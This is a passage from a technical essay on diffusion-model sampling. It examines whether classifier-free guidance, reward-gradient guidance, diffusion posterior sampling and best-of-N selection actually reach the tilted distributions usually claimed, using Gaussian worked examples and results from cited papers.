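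For images, neither training nor sampling involves computing this cost, which would require $\log p_0$. Berner and colleagues show that a related control problem, which uses noised data instead of generated runs, gives the usual bound on the log-likelihood and therefore denoising score matching. They say the control view has so far led to new algorithms only where the target density is known up to its normalising constant, as it often is in physics and Bayesian statistics.

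In that setting, their method trains the steering force directly on the cost. They tested it on mixtures of Gaussians, a funnel-shaped density and energy landscapes with up to 32 valleys in 50 dimensions, and reported better estimates than an earlier control-based sampler on every task. Sommer and colleagues instead solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation directly with compressed polynomials, which they tested in 20 dimensions.

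The earlier Path Integral Sampler solves a different control problem. It starts every run at one fixed point, and its terminal cost is the log of the ratio of the density of unsteered endpoints to the target density. Its optimal controller also produces the target distribution exactly, so minimising different costs can lead to the same outputs.

### Objectives that every sampler satisfies

One objection is that distributional objectives are too easy to find. The output distribution $q$ of any device, such as a loaded die, maximises the negative KL divergence to $q$ among all distributions. The same problem arises when the objective is written in Gibbs form, as expected reward minus a KL penalty. For any base distribution $b$ that gives every outcome some probability, the reward $\beta \log (q/b)$ makes $q$ the optimum. A die that shows six half the time therefore "maximises" an objective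 of this form, although the reward only restates the die's frequencies.

An objective has content only if it is defined without reference to the sampler's own outputs and a sampler can fail to maximise it. The negative KL divergence to the data distribution meets both conditions, because the data exist independently of the model and a sampler with a poor score estimate or too few steps will miss the maximum. But saying that a model maximises this objective means only that its outputs have the same distribution as the data, which is the same as saying that the model is accurate.

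The control cost explains the outputs less well. Its reward is the log-density of the distribution that the controller is supposed to produce, so replacing $p_0$ by any other smooth density gives a controller that is optimal for that density instead. But the control cost does distinguish between runs that produce the same outputs. Among all steering rules that lead from the same starting distribution to the same output distribution, the reverse SDE has the smallest expected steering cost, since the expected terminal cost is the same for all of them. A sampler could produce perfect outputs and still fail this condition by steering more than necessary.

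The objection does not apply to the free energy, which is defined without reference to the data or the outputs. A sampler can also fail to raise it steadily. For example, a sampler could get from variance 1 to variance 4 by first shrinking the points to variance 0.25 and then expanding them. The distribution would pass through variance 1 again on the way, and the free energy would fall back to its minimum. But the free energy is the same functional for every dataset and has no maximum, so it cannot explain why a model produces the outputs it does. The moving-target objective of Chen and colleagues is also a real constraint, since the reverse SDE satisfies it and the ODE does not, even though both produce the same distribution of outputs from a correct start.

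The objection does not apply to a tilted distribution when someone specifies the reward, the base and $\beta$ in advance. The reward might be a laboratory measurement of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, with an existing model of molecules as the base. Such a reward ranks finished molecules. A sampler aimed at the tilted distribution $q^*$ can produce a different distribution $q$, in which case $J$ falls short of its maximum by exactly $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q, q^*)$.

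## What guidance changes, and whether it targets a scalar

Guidance makes a sampler follow a prompt or class label more closely than the trained model would by itself. It is usually explained as a trade-off between a single scalar, how well the finished image fits the prompt, and how realistic the image is. If this explanation were right, guidance would give the sampler a reward that ranks finished images, which an unguided sampler lacks.

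### Two formulas and the usual claim

Let $c$ be the condition, such as the label "cat". Bayes' rule splits the score of the conditional distribution into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

Here $p_t(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the noisy item $x$ came from a clean item with condition $c$. Classifier guidance multiplies the last term by a guidance weight $\gamma$ and takes it from a separate classifier:

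$$\nabla \log p_t(x) + \gamma\, \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

Classifier-free guidance uses Bayes' rule again to remove the classifier:

$$\gamma\, \nabla \log p_t(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, \nabla \log p_t(x)$$

A single network supplies both the conditional and unconditional scores, because training sometimes replaces the condition with a blank. The two formulas are identical when the scores are exact. They give plain conditional sampling at $\gamma = 1$ and extrapolate away from the unconditional score at larger weights.

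*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) notes that plain conditional sampling tends to give incoherent images that ignore the prompt, for reasons nobody fully understands. Almost all text-to-image models therefore use classifier-free guidance with $\gamma$ above 1.

The usual claim is that the outputs then follow the tilted distribution

$$p_{0,\gamma}(x \mid c) \propto p_0(x)\, p_0(c \mid x)^\gamma.$$

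By the Gibbs principle, this distribution maximises the average of $\log p_0(c \mid x)$ minus $1/\gamma$ times the KL divergence from $p_0$. The reward would be the log-probability that a finished image shows a cat, and a larger $\gamma$ would weaken the penalty for departing from ordinary images. Versions of the claim still appear. In *REPA-G*, Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues (2026) guide a sampler with features from a reference image and state that, under certain assumptions, the modified score recovers a tilted distribution.

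### Tilting and noising do not commute

To sample from the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the scores of its noisy versions. That means tilting the clean data first and adding noise afterwards, which gives a density proportional to

$$p_t(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, p_0(c \mid x_0)^\gamma \mid x \,\right],$$

where the average runs over the clean items $x_0$ that could lie behind $x$. Guidance adds noise first. The noisy classifier is itself an average, $p_t(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[p_0(c \mid x_0) \mid x]$, so the guided score belongs to the density

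$$p_t(x)\; \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\, p_0(c \mid x_0) \mid x \,\right] \right)^\gamma.$$

The average of a power equals the power of the average only when $\gamma = 1$, when $\gamma = 0$ (where the condition drops out), or when all the clean items that could have produced $x$ fit the condition equally well.

Suppose a noisy image could have come from either of two clean images with equal probability, and that one is a cat with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At $\gamma = 3$ the correct factor is the average of the cubes, 0.365, while guidance uses the cube of the average, 0.125. For a second noisy image, whose possible clean images are all cats with probability 0.5, both factors are 0.125. The correct tilt therefore weights the first noisy image about 2.9 times as heavily as the second, while guidance weights them equally. Guidance gives too little weight to noisy images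 that might still become excellent examples.

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, derived the missing term. The correct score equals the guided score plus $(\gamma - 1)\nabla R$, where

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma - 1} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_0(c \mid x_0)^\gamma \mid x\,]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\,p_0(c \mid x_0) \mid x\,]\right)^\gamma}.$$

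This is a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and measures how much the condition would change beliefs about the clean item behind $x$. Its gradient pushes samples towards noisy items where the condition still makes a large difference. Moufad and colleagues call this gradient a repulsive force because it keeps samples from crowding together. Under suitable assumptions it shrinks like $\sigma_t^2$ as the noise goes to zero, so the errors of guidance arise at high and medium noise levels.

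The same problem affects the composition of scores, in which a sampler adds the gradients for several conditions. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues combine features in this way to put a rabbit on a volcano. For two conditions, the intended density contains $\mathbb{E}[p_0(c_1 \mid x_0)\, p_0(c_2 \mid x_0) \mid x]$, but the summed score corresponds to the product of two separate averages. The order of averaging and multiplying therefore matters even when both weights are 1. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a good rabbit (probabilities 0.9 for the rabbit and 0.1 for the volcano) or a good volcano (the reverse). The correct factor is 0.09, but the product of the separate averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sampler overrates a noisy image that can satisfy either condition but not both.

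### A scalar at every noise level, but no single distribution

The guided field passes the tests for a gradient if the scores are exact. At each noise level it is the gradient of

$$U_t(x) = \log p_t(x) + \gamma \log p_t(c \mid x).$$

So there is a scalar for every $t$. At $t = 0$, $U_0$ is the log-density of the tilted distribution, up to a constant. But the usual claim would hold only if the scalars at higher noise were the log-densities of noisy versions of that same distribution.

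A Gaussian example rules this out. Let the conditional distribution have variance 1 and the unconditional distribution variance 2, both with mean zero, and add noise of variance $s$ without rescaling. At $\gamma = 3$, the guided score is that of a Gaussian with variance $v$, where

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{3}{1+s} - \frac{2}{2+s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = s - 1 + \frac{6}{s+4}.$$

If this Gaussian were a noisy version of some clean distribution, the clean variance would be $v - s$, which is 0.5 at $s = 0$, 0.2 at $s = 1$ and −0.25 at $s = 4$. The clean distribution would therefore have to change with the noise level, and above $s = 2$ no clean distribution could produce this Gaussian, because the clean variance would be negative. Moufad and colleagues prove a similar result for another Gaussian family.

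In practice, the guided field may not be the gradient of a scalar, even at a fixed noise level. Classifier-free guidance combines the errors of two score estimates with weights $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$. This leaves equal errors unchanged but multiplies opposite errors by $2\gamma - 1$, or 14 at $\gamma = 7.5$, including any part of them that is not a gradient.

Classifier guidance can also add a term that is not the gradient of any scalar function of the noisy image. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) gives an algorithm that usually does this. Ordinary classifiers cope badly with noise, so the algorithm applies one to the estimated clean image. It then differentiates the classifier's output with respect to that estimate and adds the result to the mean of the next noisy image. The Jacobian of this term is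 the classifier's matrix of second derivatives times the denoiser's Jacobian. It would have to be symmetric for the term to be a gradient. With a perfect denoiser both matrices are symmetric, but their product usually is not.

Javid and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a classifier can become almost certain of the class of a half-finished image. The log-probability is then nearly flat, so its gradient vanishes and sampling continues almost unconditionally. In their runs, the classifier's confidence in the most confident quarter of samples was near-perfect through most of the process. They added terms that keep the gradient from vanishing, which improved the quality scores. But these terms also change the scalar whose gradient guides sampling, so there is even less reason to think the outputs follow the original tilted distribution.

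### One field, two samplers, two distributions

Bradley and Nakkiran solved the Gaussian example for both samplers. They used the noising design that shrinks items, in which the noisy conditional distribution keeps variance 1 and the noisy unconditional distribution has variance $1 + \alpha_t^2$. Under the guided ODE, each point shrinks in proportion to

$$(1 + \alpha_t^2)^{-(\gamma - 1)/2}.$$

As $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1, this factor falls to $2^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$, which is one half at $\gamma = 3$. The points start with variance 1, so the outputs have variance 0.25. The tilted distribution has variance $2/(\gamma + 1)$, or 0.5, and the guided reverse SDE gives

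$$\frac{2 - 2^{2 - 2\gamma}}{2\gamma - 1},$$

which is 0.3875. The table shows how the three variances separate as the weight grows.

| Guidance weight | Tilted distribution | Reverse SDE | ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

(Bradley and Nakkiran write that at large $\gamma$ the SDE's variance is about twice the tilted one, but their formulas give about half.)

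Without guidance, the ODE and the reverse SDE produce the same distribution because the Langevin step inside the SDE leaves the current distribution unchanged. With guidance, the Langevin step preserves the Gaussian whose score equals the guided field, but the samples do not follow that Gaussian. The ODE alone would make the final distribution too narrow. The Langevin step partly corrects this, so the SDE's final distribution has a width between the ODE's and the target's.

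Both samplers follow the same field with exact scores, so learning error and finite steps do not explain the difference. One cannot work out from the field alone what the guided outputs are optimal for.

When all the distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, the two samplers can be read as targeting the same reward with different weights. At $\gamma = 3$, the ODE's outputs follow the tilted distribution for a weight of 7, and the SDE's outputs follow the one for a weight of about 4.2. This reading depends on the Gaussian setup. In another example, Bradley and Nakkiran took two well-separated clusters, one for each class, and guided the sampler towards one of them. Nearly every point in that cluster already has $p_0(c \mid x)$ close to 1, so raising this probability to a power changes almost nothing, and the tilted distribution is nearly the same for every weight above 1. The guided samplers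 nevertheless shifted their outputs away from the cluster's mean, and the ODE's outputs were also asymmetric.

### Samples at the edge of a class

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) sharpened the point in *What does guidance do?* by using classes that do not overlap. Every item in the chosen class then has $p_0(c \mid x) = 1$. The supposed reward is therefore the same for every item in the class, and the tilted distribution is exactly the conditional distribution at every positive weight. Guidance instead concentrates the outputs at the edge of the class farthest from the other class.

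Their main theorem concerns two equally common classes on the line, one spread over $[a, b]$ and the other over $[-b, -a]$. For a large weight $\gamma$, the guided ODE produces an output within $b/\sqrt{\ln \gamma}$ of the far end $b$, up to a constant factor. The probability of an exception falls exponentially as $\gamma$ grows.

A mixture of two Gaussians with means −1 and +1 and variance 1 makes the mechanism visible. In the design that shrinks items, the ODE guided towards the class at +1 simplifies to

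$$\frac{dx}{d\alpha_t} = 1 + 2(\gamma - 1)\; p_t(\text{other class} \mid x).$$

The 1 is the ordinary conditional motion, which shifts the starting Gaussian from mean 0 to mean 1, and the rest is the effect of guidance. This effect is strongest early, when a noisy item could still belong to either class, and fades once the other class has become implausible. By then the item has moved a long way, and for these Gaussian classes nothing later moves it back. At $\gamma = 5$, the median guided output is about 2.55, whereas the median of the tilted distribution is about 1.6. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for large weights, nearly all outputs lie above $\sqrt{\gamma - 1}$.

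When classes are bounded, a guided run overshoots the edge of its class while the noise is high, and the conditional score then pulls it back. The overshoot takes the run through regions with few training examples. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that even when the average error of a score estimate is arbitrarily small, a large enough guidance weight can send almost every output outside the support of the data. The weight needed grows extremely slowly as the error shrinks, like the square root of a double logarithm. This may be why very strong guidance distorts images. They suggest using the largest weight at which runs do not overshoot and come back, and they tested this rule on synthetic data and images.

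So the outputs tend to lie far from the other class, but this tendency comes from the earlier steps of the sampling run. In the bounded case, ranking items by $p_0(c \mid x)$ could not produce it, because all the items tie.

### A model of mode collapse

In the examples so far, the unconditional distribution contains every class and the conditional distribution is one simple piece of it. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that in trained networks the unconditional distribution is instead the simpler of the two. Unconditional samples look much worse than conditional ones, which suggests that the unconditional network has learned only a blurred summary of the data.

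Their model therefore makes the unconditional distribution a single Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, for example one of close-ups of a dog and one of dogs on grass. Cluster $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and all the means lie at the same distance $R$ from $\bar\mu$, measured in units of $\Sigma$. The starting noise also has covariance $\Sigma$. These choices make the guided ODE solvable.

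As the noise falls, the guided velocity per unit of $\alpha_t$ is

$$\bar\mu + \gamma \sum_k w_k(t,x)\, (\mu_k - \bar\mu),$$

where $w_k(t,x)$ is the probability that the noisy item came from cluster $k$. Now consider a magnified mixture, whose cluster means lie at $\bar\mu + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar\mu)$ and whose clusters have covariance $\gamma\Sigma$. The plain ODE for this mixture has exactly the same velocity, because the larger distances and the larger covariance cancel in the formula for $w_k$. If the sampler started from noise of covariance $\gamma\Sigma$, it would generate the magnified mixture exactly.

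It actually starts from covariance $\Sigma$. The output density is therefore the magnified mixture multiplied by the ratio of the two starting densities:

$$W(x) = \gamma^{n/2} \exp\left( -\frac{\gamma - 1}{2\gamma}\, \| z(x) \|^2 \right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to the output $x$. The length of $z(x)$ is again measured in units of $\Sigma$. The factor is largest at the output of zero starting noise, where $z(x) = 0$.

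Pfrommer and colleagues find that guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster from the unconditional average and concentrates the outputs around the zero-noise output. They also show that this concentration has a limit. Around the zero-noise output, $W$ behaves like a bell curve whose variance, in units of $\Sigma$, never falls below 1, however large the weight.

This concentration is relative to the magnified mixture, not to the unguided outputs. If all the cluster means coincide with $\bar\mu$, the conditional and unconditional distributions are equal and guidance does nothing, because the magnified mixture and the factor $W$ in the formula cancel exactly. Pfrommer and colleagues' proof of the limit also implies that the guided ODE never brings two runs closer together, in units of $\Sigma$, than their starting noises were.

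The zero-noise output can even be rare. In one of their examples, the conditional distribution has two equally weighted clusters at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a Gaussian centred at 0. By symmetry, a run that starts from zero noise stays at 0. $W$ has its maximum there, but raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 moves the clusters out to −9 and +9, which reduces the actual density at 0 by a factor of about 8,000.

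The model does predict a loss of variety when the clusters are unequal. If they hold 70 and 30 per cent of the conditional distribution without guidance, the smaller cluster's share falls to 18 per cent at $\gamma = 3$ and 3.5 per cent at $\gamma = 12$, and it goes to zero as $\gamma$ increases further. This happens because only runs that start below a threshold go to the smaller cluster, and the threshold moves outwards in proportion to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The limit on the concentration therefore does not guarantee that less common kinds of image survive.

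### Tests on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B (a more recent text-to-image model) and two ImageNet models they trained themselves. They used four prompts or classes per model. For each one, they generated 10,000 images at every guidance weight from the same starting noises, then clustered the unguided images.

To look for magnification, they measured each cluster along a line from the average unconditional sample to the cluster's average at $\gamma = 12$. As the weight rose, the samples moved along this line but showed no net movement along random directions. This agrees with the model, but the test is lenient because the line was drawn towards where the samples end up at $\gamma = 12$.

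A more demanding prediction is that $W$ thins out each cluster's outer side, away from the condition's average, and leaves a longer tail on the inner side. The measured distributions became skewed in this direction at large weights, even after rescaling to the same mean and variance.

The zero-noise output was harder to examine because the networks never see an all-zero input at the highest noise level in training, and some prompts produced flat or striped images. The researchers instead took ordinary noise and removed only its coarse structure, by setting the lowest 75 per cent of the frequencies along each axis to zero. This usually produced clean images with a centred, standard composition. As the guidance weight rose, ordinary samples came to resemble these images, though some variation remained.

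They then asked whether these images predict which way a model will collapse. They screened 54 prompts for FLUX-Klein-9B and kept 29 that gave two kinds of image without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right. A vision-language model labelled 512 images per prompt at each guidance weight. They feature the five prompts with the largest increases among those that began fairly evenly split, so these results overstate the typical effect. For these prompts, the kind shown by the low-frequency-zeroed images became more common as the weight increased, but the other kind did not disappear. The model predicts a moderate effect for nearly even splits. For example, a cluster with a 45 per cent share should keep about 33 per cent at $\gamma = 12$.

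### A ranking of images or a property of the starting noise?

In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, $W$ is only a ratio of two Gaussian densities of starting noise. It doesn't include any measure of how good, realistic or cat-like the image is, so an image that becomes more common as guidance increases isn't necessarily one the system prefers.

Changing the distribution of the starting noise changes which output is favoured, even though the field stays the same. A ranking of images would not depend on this distribution. With starting covariance $\gamma\Sigma$ instead of $\Sigma$, $W$ equals 1 everywhere and no output is favoured. If the starting Gaussian is centred on a vector $m$ instead of zero, $W$ is largest at the output produced from the starting noise $m\gamma/(\gamma - 1)$, which is $1.5\,m$ at $\gamma = 3$.

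Pfrommer and colleagues tried the wider starting noise on their image models. The images had severe artefacts, as expected from unfamiliar inputs, so they are weak evidence about what a perfect model would do. Images from the usual noise had a more uniform layout and style, which fits the idea that the narrower starting noise produces the uniformity.

The field matters because it determines which image a starting noise of zero turns into. That image often looks like a standard example of its class, so an observer who saw only the outputs might reasonably infer a preference for standard examples. That inference would apply only to one sampler with one starting distribution. The theory covers only the ODE. The reverse SDE keeps adding fresh noise, so its outputs depend much less on where they started.

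The model also doesn't capture all of the loss of variety, because it gives the conditional and unconditional distributions the same covariance, an assumption Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example the covariances differ, and guidance narrows the outputs around the mean even though there are no clusters to choose between. Trained models probably combine both effects. Pfrommer and colleagues add that better unconditional models might make guidance less useful and their own assumptions less accurate.

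### Samplers that reach the tilted distribution

The mismatch can be repaired, and a repaired sampler would have the objective that the usual claim describes. Bradley and Nakkiran start from an identity. One step of the guided SDE equals one step of the plain conditional ODE followed by one Langevin step aimed at the guided density for a weight of $2\gamma - 1$:

$$\gamma\, s_c + (1-\gamma)\, s_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (2\gamma - 1)\, s_c + (2 - 2\gamma)\, s_u \right],$$

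where $s_c$ and $s_u$ are the conditional and unconditional scores. Ordinary guidance is thus a predictor that lowers the noise and a corrector that sharpens the result, with only one corrector step at each noise level.

The natural fix is to make the corrector target the guided density with weight $\gamma$ and run it for many steps before lowering the noise again. This works even though the guided densities are not noisy versions of one clean distribution, because they form a path from pure noise to the tilted distribution and Langevin dynamics converges to each of them in turn. Ten corrector steps per noise level take about ten times as many network evaluations as ordinary guidance, and even ten may be too few if the density has separate peaks. Bradley and Nakkiran ran a version of this sampler on Stable Diffusion XL, mainly to show how its settings affect the images.

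Moufad and colleagues describe particle methods as an alternative. These methods denoise many particles in parallel and weight them so that the weighted collection approximates the guided density at each noise level. Producing a single sample requires several particles, each with its own network evaluations.

Moufad and colleagues' method relies on the missing term being small at low noise. It first draws a sample with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_*$, and removes it with guidance. As $\sigma_*$ goes to zero, the distribution that this procedure settles into approaches the tilted one, but each round changes the sample less. The Gaussian example with $\gamma = 3$ shows this trade-off, with the procedure starting from the conditional variance of 1 and the target at 0.5.

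| Noise added per round ($\sigma_*$) | Variance after two rounds | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.391 |

With $\sigma_* = 0.1$, the long-run answer is nearly right, but the method takes about 200 rounds to come within 0.01 of that answer. With very large $\sigma_*$, the method becomes ordinary guidance, which gives a variance of 0.25.

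The ImageNet experiments used two rounds with $\sigma_*$ at 1 or 2 and kept the total number of steps the same as for ordinary guidance. The Fréchet inception distance improved from 2.30 to 1.78 for a small model and from 1.81 to 1.48 for a large one. More than two rounds made the images worse because each round had fewer steps. These scores compare the outputs with real photographs, not with the tilted distribution, so they don't measure how close the sampler came to its target. A simpler method that applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels, and is not designed to sample from the tilted distribution, did about as well (1.71 and 1.50).

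In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) keep the ordinary sampler but vary the guidance weight with the noise level. They choose the schedule that minimises the KL divergence from the sampler's actual output distribution to the tilted distribution of clean images. By the Gibbs principle, this is the same as maximising the objective that all guidance is usually claimed to maximise. Finding the schedule requires repeated sampling runs and estimates of how the two score fields spread or compress nearby points, but once it is fixed, generation takes no more compute than usual.

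In the Gaussian example, a constant weight of 2 makes the ODE reach the tilted distribution for weight 3 exactly, since both distributions have variance 0.5. An exact match is not guaranteed for more complicated data, because a schedule provides only one number per noise level and cannot adjust every feature of the output distribution separately. On ImageNet and on captioned photographs, the learned schedules gave trade-offs between fitting the condition and covering the data that were competitive with or better than those from constant weights.

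A perfect correction might also remove what users value in guidance. When classes do not overlap, the tilted distribution is the same as the conditional distribution, so a sampler that reached it would produce the same outputs as one without guidance. Trained networks produce poor images without guidance, which is why people began using it.

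## Sampling towards an explicit reward

An engineer can write a scalar reward $r(x)$ directly into the sampling procedure. The reward can come from a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an image), a verifier that checks whether an image matches its prompt, or a measured property such as brightness. This does not make it obvious what the procedure maximises. It could push every output towards the highest reward, or it could produce the tilted distribution, with density proportional to $b(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, which maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model $b$. Many procedures do neither of these exactly.

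### Adding the reward's gradient

The most direct method adds a multiple of $\nabla r(x)$ to the score at every noise level. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. If all real data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the reward is linear with a gradient perpendicular to it, every real item has the same reward. The added gradient still pushes samples out of the subspace, and Guo and colleagues prove that the average output stays a substantial distance outside it.

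Their remedy is to apply the reward to the estimated clean item, $\hat{x}_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]$, and to differentiate through the denoiser. By Tweedie's formula, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x\, r(\hat{x}_0(x)) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x]\; \nabla r(\hat{x}_0).$$

The clean items that could have produced $x$ when noise was added vary only within the subspace, so multiplying the gradient by their covariance removes the part that points out of the subspace.

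Guo and colleagues then run this guidance in rounds. Each round generates a batch, takes the reward's gradient at the batch average, and uses that gradient to guide the next batch. They assume a concave reward and restrict the score network to linear functions, which amounts to treating the data as Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the average output approaches the point in the subspace that maximises

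$$r(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. The penalty equals $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the data Gaussian and a copy of it centred on $x$. This is the reward-minus-KL objective with $\beta = \lambda$, except that the reward of the average output replaces the average reward.

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed a bound on how fast the reward's gradient changes. For standard normal data and the reward $10 - (x-3)^2$, that bound is 2. At $\lambda = 2$, the penalised maximum is at $x = 1.5$, where the reward is 7.75, below its maximum of 10. Guo and colleagues conclude that guidance alone cannot reach the global maximum. Their condition is only sufficient, so it does not rule out other settings that come closer, but the guided outputs in their simulations levelled off below the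 maximum.

Refitting the score network to its own guided outputs after every round removes the penalty for departing from the original data. Each round then penalises only departure from the previous round's outputs. In the example, refitting moves $\mu$ to 1.5, the next penalised maxima are 2.25 and 2.625, and the sequence converges to 3. Guo and colleagues prove that the reward of the average output then approaches the highest in the subspace, with a shortfall roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

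### Posterior sampling or maximisation?

The look-ahead gradient has its widest use in image restoration. Given measurements $y = Ax + e$ with Gaussian noise of precision $\tau$ (the inverse of its variance), the reward is the log-likelihood,

$$r(x) = -\frac{\tau}{2}\,\|Ax - y\|^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of images given the measurements. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the look-ahead gradient of this reward to the score of an existing model. Its name implies that it draws from the posterior.

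In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) behaves more like a search for the most probable restoration. They enlarged ImageNet photographs eightfold to 512 by 512 pixels and compared the DPS score with the score from StableSR, a diffusion model trained for this task. At almost every setting, the DPS score was farther from StableSR's than the unconditional score was. They also checked whether the DPS score averages to zero over its own distribution, as every true score does.

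| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Size of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPS, weight 0.05 | 131.0 | 0.41 |
| DPS, weight 0.3 | 150.5 | 0.51 |
| DPS, weight 1.2 | 133.0 | 1.47 |
| DPS, weight 4.8 | 58.5 | 5.86 |
| StableSR | 29.1 | 0.39 |

DPS produced good images only at the weight where its score was least like a real one. Its restorations also varied little. Over 50 samples, the average standard deviation of a pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR. The paper gives the same number, 0.3939, for both StableSR's standard deviation and the size of its average score, so one of the two may be a misprint. But the example images also show less variety under DPS.

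Xu and colleagues propose maximisation as the simplest hypothesis that fits these observations, and built an explicit maximiser to test it. At each noise level, their method takes several gradient steps towards agreement with the measurements, then projects the result onto the sphere where nearly all of the model's random next steps would lie. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 58.5 to 44.4 with about the same running time as DPS, and to 39.6 with three times the running time.

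The improvement shows that more maximisation helps, but not that DPS already maximises. The new method maximises the reward among next steps that look typical of the model. It does not literally maximise posterior density, because if the measurements carried no information, the most probable next image would be the centre of the sphere, which the projection never returns.

*Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly another effect that a wrong score can have. Sampling from the posterior requires guidance by the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r(x_0)) \mid x]$, but DPS uses the gradient of $r(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x])$. DPS thereby swaps the order of averaging and tilting, which is the same error that spoils classifier-free guidance. Porteous and colleagues express the ratio of the DPS output density to the true posterior as an average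 over noising paths. For linear measurements with Gaussian noise, they find that DPS roughly samples from the posterior that would result if the measurements were more precise than they are.

One can solve a small case by hand. Let the data be standard normal, measure $x$ directly with precision $\tau$, and suppose that the measured value is 0. The posterior has variance $1/(1+\tau)$. The DPS equation gives outputs with variance

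$$\frac{1 - e^{-2\tau}}{2\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 4$ the posterior variance is 0.2 and the DPS variance is 0.125, which would be correct for a precision of 7. A maximiser would have variance 0. The simplified formula of Porteous and colleagues gives a precision of 20, so it correctly implies that the DPS variance is too small but overstates the error. As $\tau$ grows, the DPS variance tends to half the posterior variance.

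The error can be far larger when the posterior has separate peaks. In a two-dimensional example by Porteous and colleagues, the true posterior gives two clusters equal probability, but DPS puts about 99 per cent of its samples in the cluster that agrees better with the measurement. The samples still spread out within that cluster.

The standard DPS code strengthens the reward further by dividing the guidance by the size of the remaining mismatch and ignoring the step size. Porteous and colleagues calculate that this amounts to penalising $\|A(x) - y\|$ with a weight of several thousand. The gradient of this penalty does not shrink as the mismatch approaches zero, so the sampler overshoots and oscillates around the images that fit. Practitioners avoid the oscillation by switching guidance off before sampling ends, which introduces a second bias.

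An overweighted reward explains much of what Xu and colleagues saw, but perhaps not all of it. Eightfold downsampling leaves 63 of every 64 numbers in the image undetermined. All images that match the measurements have the same reward, whatever its weight, so the weight alone does not explain why the undetermined detail varies so little.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, also complicate the reading of sampling as maximisation. They compare samplers with a posterior computed from a finite set of training examples, which becomes exact as the set grows. Depending on its weight setting, DPS relied too much or too little on the measurements at intermediate noise levels. It could return images that the measurements rule out, or images that fit the measurements but are implausible under the data distribution. These errors arose even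 when the posterior had a single peak, as long as the data distribution had several.

### Keeping the best of N

A much simpler procedure needs no gradient and no change to the sampler. The base model generates $N$ finished items, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Let $F(x)$ be the share of base outputs whose reward is no higher than that of $x$. For $x$ to win, the other $N-1$ items must all score lower, so the density of the winner is

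$$q(x) = N\, F(x)^{N-1}\, b(x).$$

If ties have probability zero, $F(x)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base, and the KL divergence from the base is

$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats, whatever the reward. When individual outputs have appreciable probability, the divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), a study of language models, derives a bound that accounts for this. For a base model that returns each of two outputs half the time, the bound never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $N$ is.

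Suppose the rewards of base outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The best of 16 outputs then has an average reward of about 1.77. Exponentially tilting a standard normal gives a normal with variance 1 and mean $1/\beta$, whose divergence from the original is $1/(2\beta^2)$. At the same divergence of 1.84 nats, the tilted distribution has a mean reward of 1.92.

| | Base | Best of 16 | Exponential tilt |
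|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
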